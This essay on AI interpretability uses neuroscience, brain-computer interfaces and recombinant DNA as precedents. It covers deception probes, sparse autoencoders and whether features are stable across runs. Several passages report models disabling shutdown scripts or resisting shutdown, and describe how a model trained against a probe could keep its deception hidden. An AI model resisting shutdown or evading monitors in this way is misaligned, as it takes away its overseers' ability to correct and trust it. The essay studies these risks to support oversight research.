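President Barack Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, and American neuroscientists were sceptical too. Officials put it on hold, appointed 15 brain experts and let scientists shape the programme through a year of public workshops. The resulting plan was to build tools for monitoring, measuring and stimulating the brain, and many teams competed for grants through ordinary peer review. The programme had no central model of the brain and was much larger than the Human Brain Project. The US National Institutes of Health asked for $4.5 billion over 12 years, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014).

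The BRAIN Initiative has produced results of the type it promised. In 2023 researchers it supported published a catalogue of more than 5,000 cell types in the mouse brain. In 2025 a related programme published a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, including roughly half a billion synapses. Blue Brain needed data like these ten years earlier, when it had to estimate most of the connections in its model.

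A programme that promises tools is easier to complete than one that promises understanding, so comparing the US BRAIN Initiative with the Human Brain Project makes the American programme look a little better than it should. The initiative has not explained how the brain works either, and psychiatric patients have seen few benefits so far. Its more modest promises also did not protect its budget, which fell by about 40% in 2024.

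### Park's warning to Anthropic

In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter Park uses the Human Brain Project as a "cautionary tale" for Anthropic, which raised $580 million in 2022 and planned to interpret large models circuit by circuit. He argues that the project wasted $1.6 billion because the brain is computationally irreducible, and that its failure was predictable because hundreds of neuroscientists were willing to give up funding over the project.

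The $1.6 billion was a planned budget, and much of it never arrived. Irreducibility also seems to be the wrong explanation for the project's failure. An irreducible system can't be predicted without running it, but Markram wanted to run a simulated brain. The project retreated from that goal in 2015 because it lacked the measurements to build the simulation and had no agreement about its purpose. Nobody got as far as simulating a whole human brain in the detail Markram wanted and finding it unpredictable.

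AI developers don't face the step at which the project failed, because a neural network's weights and the code that runs them are already an exact copy of the trained network, with every connection in place. Fairhall's objection to a brain without a body also has much less force, because a language model takes in text and responds to it.

A developer with a newly trained model is therefore roughly where Markram would have been if he had kept his promise. She has a complete simulation and still cannot explain why it gives the answers it does. This supports Lindsay's doubt about what anyone would learn from a brain in a computer, though the evidence comes from AI because the Human Brain Project never got far enough to find out. For the same reason, the project's history is very little evidence of how long it takes to get from a perfect copy to an explanation.

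Having the copy does make the search easier. Markram's plan to use a simulated brain as a test bed was circular because scientists would have needed to understand the brain to build the simulation. People can train a language model without understanding it, and interpretability researchers use models as test beds whenever they ablate part of one.

Park's warning applies more strongly to the habit of collecting data before thinking. Prospect's *Why we shouldn't map the brain* describes a feeling within the project that "data comes first, thinking can wait", and interpretability researchers could make the same mistake with lists of features. Anthropic's 30 million features from one model don't explain that model, and there is no reason to expect that 100 million would. The safeguard is a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Frégnac and Laurent wanted this, and Olah and colleagues had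 asked for the same from claims about circuits.

### Promising a result by a date

Markram's ten years ended in 2019. People could still argue about how much the project had achieved because nobody had agreed what a simulated brain would have to do. The Human Genome Project, by contrast, set out to read about three billion letters of DNA, so anyone could check how many were left. David Hansel, a neuroscientist who was not part of the Human Brain Project, told Scientific American that the project had no list of reasonable questions and that its goal was basically "to understand the brain".

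Amodei's goal of an "MRI for AI" in five to ten years falls somewhere between the two. The scan's purpose is clear, but nobody can work out how likely it is to find a model's flaws without knowing how many there are. A developer could make a promise that is easier to check, for example that by a certain year, teams with access to a model's internals will find nine out of ten planted flaws that other teams miss when they can only talk to the model. That would leave out flaws that arise by themselves, but everyone would know by the end of that year whether the developer had succeeded.

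## The view that control does not need understanding: brain-computer interfaces

While the Human Brain Project was retreating from its plan to simulate a brain, other researchers were using electrodes implanted in the brain to help paralysed people type and speak. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records the activity of nerve cells and turns it into commands for a machine. Researchers have built these devices while still disagreeing about what those cells represent. Some interpretability researchers similarly want to find a signal inside a model that predicts something important, check that it works, and use it without waiting for a full explanation.

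### From spikes to a cursor

A surgeon places one or more small arrays, each with 64 or 96 electrodes, in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands to the muscles. This area still becomes active when someone tries to move a paralysed hand. Each electrode picks up nerve impulses, or spikes. A computer counts the spikes on each electrode over a few hundredths of a second, and the counts form a vector x.

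To calibrate the interface, the user tries to move a cursor towards targets on a screen. This gives the computer many pairs of a recording x and an intended velocity v. It then looks for a matrix W and a vector b such that

v ≈ Wx + b

The computer picks the W and b that minimize the sum of |v − Wx − b|² over all the pairs, usually with a penalty on large weights to keep the result from depending too much on one noisy electrode. This is linear regression, and it produces a linear decoder. From then on, the computer calculates Wx + b for each new recording and moves the cursor accordingly.

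Here is an invented example with two electrodes and a cursor that moves only right (+1) or left (−1):

| Spikes on electrode 1 | Spikes on electrode 2 | Intended movement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | +1 |
| 8 | 8 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | −1 |

The formula v = 0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 1 fits all four rows exactly. A new recording with six spikes on each electrode gives v = 0.5, so the cursor moves right at half speed.

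Recordings drift because electrodes shift slightly, scar tissue forms around them and cells die. If electrode 1 starts to pick up only half as many spikes, the first row becomes 3 and 4, which gives −0.5, and the second becomes 4 and 8, which gives −1. The cursor then goes left when the user is trying to go right. Recalibration would give v = x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 1, which fits all four rows again, but the computer can recalibrate only if it knows which way the user meant to go.

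Decoding speech takes more steps. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) describes a system that estimates every 80 milliseconds which phoneme, or speech sound, the person is trying to make. Language models then turn the phonemes into probable words. If the recording can't separate "b" from "p", the language models will still rate "I took the bus" as more probable than "I took the pus". Some of a speech interface's accuracy therefore comes from knowledge of English.

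### From email to a full-time job

In 2006 Leigh Hochberg, John Donoghue and colleagues in the American BrainGate project reported that Matthew Nagle, a young man paralysed by a stab wound, could move a cursor using 96 electrodes and a linear decoder. He could open simulated emails while talking. In 2012 the project reported that a woman paralysed by a stroke almost 15 years earlier had used a robotic arm to drink coffee.

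Early progress depended partly on users learning to work with the decoder. *A Wireless Brain-Machine Interface for Real-Time Speech Synthesis* (2009) describes a volunteer with near-total paralysis who controlled a speech synthesiser through a Kalman filter, a linear decoder that assumes the output changes smoothly. With practice, he went from hitting the right vowel 45% of the time to 70%.

By the late 2010s the best users could type about 40 characters a minute by pointing at letters. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues more than doubled that speed by asking a paralysed man to imagine writing by hand. They trained a neural network on over 30,000 imagined characters, according to *Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness*. The man wrote about 90 characters, or 18 words, a minute. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* reports an accuracy of 94.1% before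 autocorrection and 99% after.

Decoding speech was faster still. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023) describes a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. She reached 62 words a minute, with a word error rate of 9.1% for a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% for a 125,000-word vocabulary. A second team reported 78 words a minute with a 25% error rate, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. People type on smartphones at about 36 words a minute and talk at about 160, as *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* notes.

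The 2024 system was the first that a person could rely on for conversation. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* reports that its user, a 45-year-old man with ALS, reached 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary and 97.5% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. In 2025 the same group decoded his attempted speech directly into a synthetic voice. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* reports that the delay was under 10 milliseconds and that the decoder also picked up his intended speaking rate and intonation. Listeners understood a little under 60% of the words, compared with about 4% of his unaided speech. Also in 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that participants only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. To protect private thoughts, they tested a version that started decoding only after the user imagined a password.

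*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that the man from the 2024 study used his interface at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He communicated about 183,000 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set up the system. In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that the first person with its fully implanted device, a woman in Michigan, had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone.

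The man's everyday results were much worse than the laboratory test suggested. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right. His everyday sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if errors were independent, about 92% of them should have been fully correct at that accuracy. He rated 53% as correct without editing. Much of the gap has ordinary causes. The 53% includes months with older decoders, his ratings were strict, and he sometimes ran several sentences together or was tired.

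### What the motor cortex encodes

Decoders improved while neuroscientists were still arguing about what the decoded activity represented. In the 1960s Edward Evarts found that many cells in a monkey's motor cortex fire according to the force the animal uses. In 1982 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found that cells also respond to the direction of a reach. Each cell fires most for a preferred direction, and its firing rate falls off roughly as a cosine as the reach turns away from it. Multiplying each cell's preferred direction by the change in its firing rate and adding the results gives a vector that points close to where the arm is going. Georgopoulos called this the population vector. It is also a linear decoder, though its weights come from a theory of what each cell represents.

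Emanuel Todorov argued in 2000 that cells that simply drive the muscles would also appear to encode direction and speed, because of how muscles and limbs work. In 2012, Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues proposed a third account, which treats the whole population of cells as a dynamical system in which the current pattern of activity largely determines the next. During a reach the pattern rotates in a regular way, which can generate the signals the muscles need even if no single cell represents anything a person could name.

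A decoder can work whichever account is right, because force, direction, speed and muscle activity all vary together during a reach, and regression needs only a correlation that lasts. In the invented example, electrode 2 records the same counts for right (4 and 8) as for left, so its counts alone don't indicate direction. The decoder still gives it a weight of −0.25, because subtracting it cancels background activity that the two electrodes share. The negative weight is therefore not evidence that the cells near electrode 2 encode leftward movement.

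Even anatomy has been only a loose guide to where to put electrodes. Card and colleagues report that the man in the 2026 study, whose electrodes are all in the speech area, controls a cursor about as well as people with electrodes in the hand area. One of the larger gains in cursor control came in 2012, when Vikash Gilja and colleagues roughly doubled a decoder's performance by refitting it on the assumption that a monkey always means to head straight for the target.

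Theory has sometimes helped. In 2015 Jonathan Kao and colleagues built a decoder based on the dynamical account, and monkeys controlled a cursor better with it. In 2020 Alan Degenhart and colleagues corrected for drift by relying on the idea that a population's activity has a stable underlying shape. They matched the new shape to the old one, which let them repair the decoder without information about what the monkey intended. The simple method requires that information.

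### A probe is a decoder

A linear decoder computes Wx + b from firing rates, and a linear probe computes w·x + b from a network's activations. The four rows in the table could also be the values of two activations while a model makes four statements, with +1 for a lie and −1 for the truth. The best-fitting weights are again 0.5 and −0.25, with a constant of −1. A new statement with both activations at 6 scores 0.5, so a probe that flags scores above zero as lies would flag it. In practice, researchers usually fit probes with logistic regression, which penalises errors differently, but the resulting formula has the same form.

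The comparison with interfaces therefore supports reading a model more than changing one. In a BCI, the user controls the cursor and the researchers don't control anything in the user's brain, so steering a model is closer to deep brain stimulation.

Probes have done well in tests similar to those used to build them. In February 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained probes on the model Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on scenarios such as concealing insider trading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers. The team still concluded that they were not good enough for a robust defence. One reason is that false alarms can far outnumber real cases when deception is rare. If ten conversations in a million involve deception, such a probe would catch nine or ten of them and also flag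 about 10,000 innocent ones.

Probes can also do badly when conditions change. In January 2026, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes trained on short inputs to detect misuse of Gemini models did badly on long ones. This resembles electrode drift, because the probe's formula stayed the same while the activations changed. They designed probes that handled the change better, and Google now uses some of them in Gemini. Probes need very little extra computation because they reuse activations the model already computes.

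### Google DeepMind changes direction

In early December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, gave its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. It would try the simplest methods first and measure progress on "proxy tasks" that researchers can test on today's models.

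Sparse autoencoders were the main disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 improving them and judged its progress by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations, but nobody knew how that accuracy related to what the tool could do. The team expected classifiers built on a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this was mostly false. In results published in March 2025, a plain linear probe for harmful requests was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request it had not seen in training, while classifiers limited to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds.

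In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that linear probes and steering vectors do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

Sometimes the simplest method doesn't require looking inside the model. Researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down partway through a series of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown did, it always complied. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this wording, so confusion about priority explained Gemini's behaviour but not every case of resistance.

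The team knows that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team recommends continually asking how a method could do well on the proxy and still fail at the real goal. This is good advice, but it depends on someone thinking of the right failure.

### Leo Gao's reply

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing in a personal capacity. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and may mislead. A proper debugger shows all at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also thinks future systems will look very different from current ones. Knowing why a safety method works lets developers tell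 which changes might break it; otherwise, they may get no warning.

Gao argues that ambitious work does have ways to measure progress. Researchers can, for example, silence everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the model still does the task. In 2022 a well-known study traced how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit it found had more than two dozen attention heads (the units that move information between words). Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts. But the team does this in models it trains from scratch to be readable, and Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing models. By his own account, every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think up.

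A commenter raised much the same objection about size as Hendrycks and Hiscott, and added that anyone who accepts good approximate answers is already doing pragmatic work. Gao says full understanding might be impossible, so the disagreement is partly about how to divide effort. Even *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the new programme, grants that it is hard to persuade people to support slow research with no definite benefit when they expect powerful AI soon.

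The record of brain-computer interfaces supports Nanda's view of what works first. Gao worries about what happens after conditions change, and interfaces keep working through such changes mainly because the user is there to recalibrate them.

### Ether, aspirin and lithium

People who defend using things that nobody can explain usually cite medicine. The dentist William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in Boston in 1846, and scientists still don't agree on how anaesthetics make people unconscious. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium without agreeing on how it works. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles under it, on the theory that taking more tissue would prevent a recurrence,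 until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

The argument is sound up to a point, and requiring a full explanation of every safety tool would rule out some good ones. But anaesthesia took a long time to become trusted. In 1954 Henry Beecher and Donald Todd estimated that it contributed to about one death in every 1,560 operations at ten American hospitals. The figure in rich countries is now nearer one in 100,000, mostly because of better drugs, training and monitoring. Lithium poisoning killed some early users, and the drug became safe once doctors measured its level in the blood. AI developers usually replace a model long before it could build up such a record.

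A model with a good record of prediction can also fail once people act on its predictions. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The models accurately rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, which saved them. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that was keeping them alive. More patient records of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, but someone who could see what the model had learned about asthma would have spotted it.

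### A user who wants the decoder to work

The man in the 2026 study rated his sentences as he went and corrected more than 23,000 of them, while his decoder recalibrated itself in the background. Whenever it made a mistake, he knew what the sentence should have been and wanted to correct it. A probe for deception has no such user. Developers may have no confirmed example of the failure they most want to catch, a capable model that deliberately hides its aims, so they train the probe on lies they have asked for or planted.

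Reading the brain of someone who doesn't cooperate is a closer comparison, and the results are much worse. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues used brain scans to tell whether people were lying, with 100% accuracy. When the participants made tiny finger and toe movements at chosen moments, accuracy fell to 33%. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues reconstructed the gist of stories from brain scans of people listening to them, but participants could defeat the decoder by silently doing another task, such as naming animals.

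It isn't clear that a language model could hide its activations on purpose like this, but it might not have to. If developers train a model to stop setting off a probe, training will favour any internal change that stops the probe from firing, including changes that leave the deception in place. A commenter on Gao's post gives this as the main limit on pragmatic methods, and it is a good reason to use probes for monitoring but not in training.

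Degenhart's repair is the most encouraging precedent for a probe without labels, because it used knowledge of the signal's structure in place of the user's usual effort. It suggests that developers could carry a probe over from one version of a model to the next without collecting new examples of lies, if the structure around the old signal survived. But the monkey was still making the same movements, and the method would not help with a kind of deception that the old probe could not detect.

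## The view that molecular biology is the better precedent: recombinant DNA

Brain-computer interfaces work without a full explanation of the signals they use, whereas in molecular biology the explanation came first and control followed soon after. James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, and US regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria 29 years later, in 1982. By comparison, 265 years passed between Leeuwenhoek's letter about bacteria and the first treatment of a patient with purified penicillin. Optimists about interpretability have no better precedent than molecular biology, but it applies only if neural networks contain something like the genetic code.

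### From the double helix to insulin

DNA consists of two strands of chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A always sits opposite T, and C opposite G, so each strand determines the other. A cell can therefore copy its DNA by separating the strands and rebuilding the missing half of each. Watson and Crick worked this out partly from Rosalind Franklin's X-ray measurements.

The structure did not show what the letters meant. Cells make proteins by linking 20 kinds of amino acid in an order specified by a gene. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei made an artificial strand of RNA, the working copy that cells make of a gene, using only the letter U (RNA's version of T). They added it to the contents of broken bacteria and got a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. By 1966 Nirenberg's group and others had worked out the whole code. Cells read the letters in threes, which gives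 4³ = 64 combinations. Sixty-one stand for amino acids and three mark the end of a protein. For example, GGC ATC GTT GAA spells the first four amino acids of one of insulin's two chains. With minor exceptions, bacteria, oak trees and people use the same code.

Biologists then needed a way to edit genes, and they found the tools in bacteria, which defend themselves against viruses by cutting up the viruses' DNA. In 1970 Hamilton Smith and colleagues isolated an enzyme that always cut DNA at the same short sequence. With such restriction enzymes, researchers can move a gene in four steps:

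1. They cut the DNA. The enzyme EcoRI finds the sequence GAATTC and cuts each strand after the G, which leaves every piece with a single-stranded tail that reads AATT.
2. They join the pieces. One AATT tail pairs with another that runs the opposite way, so any two pieces cut by EcoRI will stick together, whatever species they come from. Another enzyme, ligase, seals the join.
3. They insert the result into bacteria. The gene travels in a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The plasmid also carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, so a dose of that antibiotic kills any bacteria that did not take it up.
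4. They let the bacteria copy it. At one division every 20 minutes, a single bacterium has about a billion descendants after ten hours, each carrying the gene.

Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from two different viruses in 1972. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues carried out all four steps and combined genes for resistance to two antibiotics in one plasmid. The following year they and others used bacteria to copy a frog gene.

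Berg had decided not to put his own hybrid DNA into bacteria, because one of the viruses could cause tumours in rodents and the bacterium he would have used lives in the human gut. In July 1974 he and other scientists asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

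In 1977 Keiichi Itakura, Arthur Riggs, Boyer and colleagues got bacteria to make somatostatin, a human hormone. They knew the order of the hormone's 14 amino acids, so they could look up three DNA letters for each and build the gene chemically, without having to find the human gene. At first the bacteria destroyed the small hormone, so the team attached it to a large bacterial protein and then cut the hormone free. In 1978 the same group and scientists at Boyer's company, Genentech, made insulin's two chains in separate bacteria and then combined them. The drug company Eli Lilly won approval for the insulin four years later.

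### Why control came so quickly

Genentech's researchers did not need to know how a human cell decides when to make insulin, or how insulin gets other cells to absorb sugar. Biologists did not isolate the insulin receptor gene until 1985. Bacteria already had the machinery for reading genes, and because they share the genetic code with humans, they read the instructions for a human protein the way a human cell would. The researchers did need a way to switch the gene on, and they borrowed a bacterial switch that François Jacob and Jacques Monod had explained around 1960.

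The code is also discrete. A triplet either is GGC or it isn't, so a chemist can write a gene exactly. One wrong letter usually changes at most one amino acid. The codon table fits on one page, and once it was complete it applied to every gene anyone later wanted to make. Evolution had already produced enzymes that cut, join and copy DNA, so biologists could purify them instead of inventing their own tools.

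The product was easy to check as well. Frederick Sanger had worked out insulin's full amino acid sequence by 1955. Chemists could compare the bacterial insulin with natural insulin and test whether it lowered an animal's blood sugar. AI developers have no reference sample of an honest model to compare theirs with.

This also limits what the insulin example shows. Doctors had treated diabetes with insulin from pigs and cattle since 1922, so recombinant DNA gave them a better supply of a treatment they already had.

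### Where the speed ran out

Most human traits do not depend on a single gene. In 2022 a study of 5.4 million people found about 12,000 places in the genome where DNA differences are linked to height. Together they account for only about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, and editing one of them would make no visible difference.

Gene regulation was another obstacle. A nerve cell and a liver cell carry the same genes but differ in which ones they use. The stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off may lie far from the genes they control, and their effect depends on which proteins the cell contains. Biologists have no table for interpreting these switches like the 64-entry table for the genetic code. They had read nearly the whole human genome by 2003, but they still cannot reliably predict from the sequence alone how active a gene will be in a particular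 cell.

Gene therapy progressed slowly. In 1990 a team at the US National Institutes of Health took white blood cells from a four-year-old girl, Ashanthi DeSilva, added a working copy of a gene she lacked and returned them. She stayed on a drug that replaced the missing enzyme, so nobody could tell how much the gene had helped. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder, died of a violent immune reaction four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a virus carrying a corrected gene. Trials in Paris and London then restored the immune systems of boys born without working ones, but five of the 20 boys developed leukaemia and one of them died. The virus used to deliver the gene had inserted it next to genes that can cause cancer. US regulators did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017.

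In each case, researchers could write the correct gene but could not deliver it safely or choose where it inserted in the genome. AI developers have neither problem because they can change any weight in a model directly.

### Six months from diagnosis to treatment

Choosing where to cut DNA became much easier in 2012, when Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues turned CRISPR, another bacterial defence against viruses, into an editing tool. A researcher designs a short strand of RNA with about 20 letters that match the target, and the strand guides a cutting enzyme there. US regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in December 2023, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter without cutting both strands. In *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, Li, Li and Li (2026)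 consider it well suited to severe metabolic diseases of newborns, because most cases come from a specific small error in a gene.

In February 2025, a baby known as KJ received the first dose of a base editor made for him alone, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which treated him. He had CPS1 deficiency, in which the liver cannot process the nitrogen in protein and toxic ammonia builds up. In the copy of the gene he inherited from his father, one wrong letter had turned the triplet for an amino acid into a stop signal, so his cells could not make the full protein from that copy. The editor changed the letter back. NIH's *Infant with rare, incurable disease is first to successfully receive personalized gene* gives the time from diagnosis to treatment as six months and describes a platform that researchers could adapt to many other genetic disorders.

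*Advances in CRISPR Base Editing* reports that after two infusions KJ could eat more protein, needed half as much of his medicine and got through viral infections without the ammonia crises they would probably have caused. His liver enzymes rose temporarily. This is one child, and doctors do not know how long the benefit will last. But Gelsinger's disorder involved the same chemical pathway, and both were treated in the same city, about 25 years apart.

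KJ's disease shared the features that made insulin an easy case. His doctors could trace it to one letter in a known gene, the liver readily takes up the fat particles that carried the editor, and a blood test could show whether the treatment worked. The genetic code let researchers move quickly on a disease like his, but they have had no comparable success with common conditions that involve thousands of genes.

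### Directions as a possible alphabet

A network's weights are just numbers, with no obvious letters. The leading candidate for a basic unit is the feature, and many researchers think each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If a layer has two neurons, its activations are a point on a sheet of paper, and a direction is an arrow from the origin. With 4,000 neurons the space has 4,000 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. On this view, known as the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum

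x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

where each a is a concept's direction and each z says how strongly the concept is present. For a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon, the few terms above zero might stand for tennis, each player, England and a decisive victory.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah wrote that splitting activations into features, parts that people can understand separately, seems essential to mechanistic interpretability. But he found no fully satisfactory definition of a feature. If any function of the input counts, then a detector for "cars and cats", which looks like an arbitrary mixture, is as much a feature as a detector for cars, which looks like a real unit. He preferred to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be split, which assumes that such units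 exist.

Superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons, makes the units harder to find. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for a feature is the sum of each neuron's activation times the matching number in the feature's direction, or zero if that sum is negative. When only the first feature is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features show up at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel to (0, 0), the same activations as when no feature is active.

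The trick therefore works only if few features are active at once. Text seems to meet this condition, since a sentence about tennis involves few of the things a model knows about. Sparse autoencoders rely on the same assumption to recover the directions. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, compare the resulting features to the symbols of an unknown language, and think that writing a dictionary for them would be a bigger job than deciphering cuneiform. They found features for plural nouns whose removal made small models choose singular verbs. But they say people still have to judge whether an autoencoder has found a model's real units.

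### Whether two dictionaries agree

Nirenberg's result depended on other laboratories getting the same amino acid when they repeated his experiment. Researchers can run a similar check on a sparse autoencoder by training it again on the same model from different random starting weights and counting how many features reappear. They usually count two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is at least 0.7. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never reach 0.7, so a match is unlikely to be luck. But this threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees between the directions, which is much less exact than a triplet of DNA.

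The first large checks found poor agreement between runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the model Llama 3 8B and found that two runs shared only 30% of their features. With smaller dictionaries on a smaller model, 42% were shared, and even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so every run had probably missed some real patterns.

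Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the features are complete and whether they can be divided further. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, and some improved its accuracy, so the smaller one had left information out. They also trained a second autoencoder on the first one's features, which split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The training objective encourages such compounds. For example, a dictionary with three colours and three shapes needs two active features to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with all nine combinations needs only one, so it looks sparser even though it contains nothing new.

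Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger check, with more encouraging results, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features appeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%. The unstable features mostly responded to rare fragments of text and had little effect on the model's predictions. Although these features differed individually between runs, as a group they covered much the same region of activation space each time.

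Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the procedure on an untrained network with random weights. Hardly any features were stable, yet automatically written explanations of them could still score well. A sensible-sounding explanation is therefore poor evidence that a feature is real.

Some concepts may have no natural units to find. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models arrange continuous concepts such as temperature, age and colour along curves and surfaces, and days of the week in a circle. An autoencoder has to cover a circle with several straight directions, and many sets of directions do this equally well. Different runs would then produce different dictionaries without any of them being wrong. The dictionaries could still be useful for some purposes. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations,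 reports that features varied between dictionaries, but that its measure of causal localisation was stable across networks trained from different starting points.

### The strongest evidence for basic units

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the best argument so far that such units exist. They prove that if every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and the inputs are varied enough, that list is essentially unique. No other list can describe the same vectors exactly with fewer features at a time, and any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many. The theorem does not show that real models meet its conditions. Peng and his coauthors note that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the hypothesis behind it.

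They therefore predicted that, if the units are real, small dictionaries would find the most common ones and larger dictionaries would keep them. To test this, they trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, often for search. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26–59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older statistical method, the overlap was usually about 1% and never more than 15%.

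Peng and colleagues also propose that Leask's compounds form because a medium-sized dictionary merges features that often occur together, and that a large enough dictionary separates them again. In one case, a feature for words beginning with "a" was present in small dictionaries, broke up in medium ones and returned in the largest.

These results are compatible with the earlier failures, because both sets of experiments suggest that common features tend to recur and rare ones often don't. This is a problem for safety research, because a plan to deceive the user is probably rare in the ordinary text that researchers train dictionaries on. It would therefore be among the features least likely to recur from one dictionary to another.

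Agreement between different models is weaker still. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 131,072 features from their two models and matched about 11,000, or roughly 8%, at a correlation of 0.7. Models may share mechanisms more than they share features. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs of each of four model sizes. In every run, these heads emerged at about the same stage of training, after roughly two billion tokens, though not always in the same place in the model. A different location need not matter much, since the same gene can sit on different chromosomes in different species.

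### What would settle it

Molecular biology would be a good precedent if independently trained dictionaries for a large chat model agreed on rare features as well as common ones, to within a few degrees, and if most of those features had counterparts in other developers' models. Researchers can already test both conditions on models with public weights. The most convincing result would resemble the somatostatin experiment, in which Itakura's team used the genetic code to build a gene without having found the original. Researchers would use a table of features and how they combine to design a change to a model that none of them had studied, and get the behaviour they predicted at the first attempt.

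The precedent would fail if agreement on rare features stayed low no matter how large the dictionaries or how long the training, or if the concepts that matter for safety turned out to be surfaces that can be divided in many equally good ways. The evidence so far seems to point more toward failure than success, though Peng's results are new and nobody has yet run the same tests on the inner layers of a large chat model. A reproducible set of surfaces might still be useful, but researchers could not look up entries in it as Itakura did with triplets.

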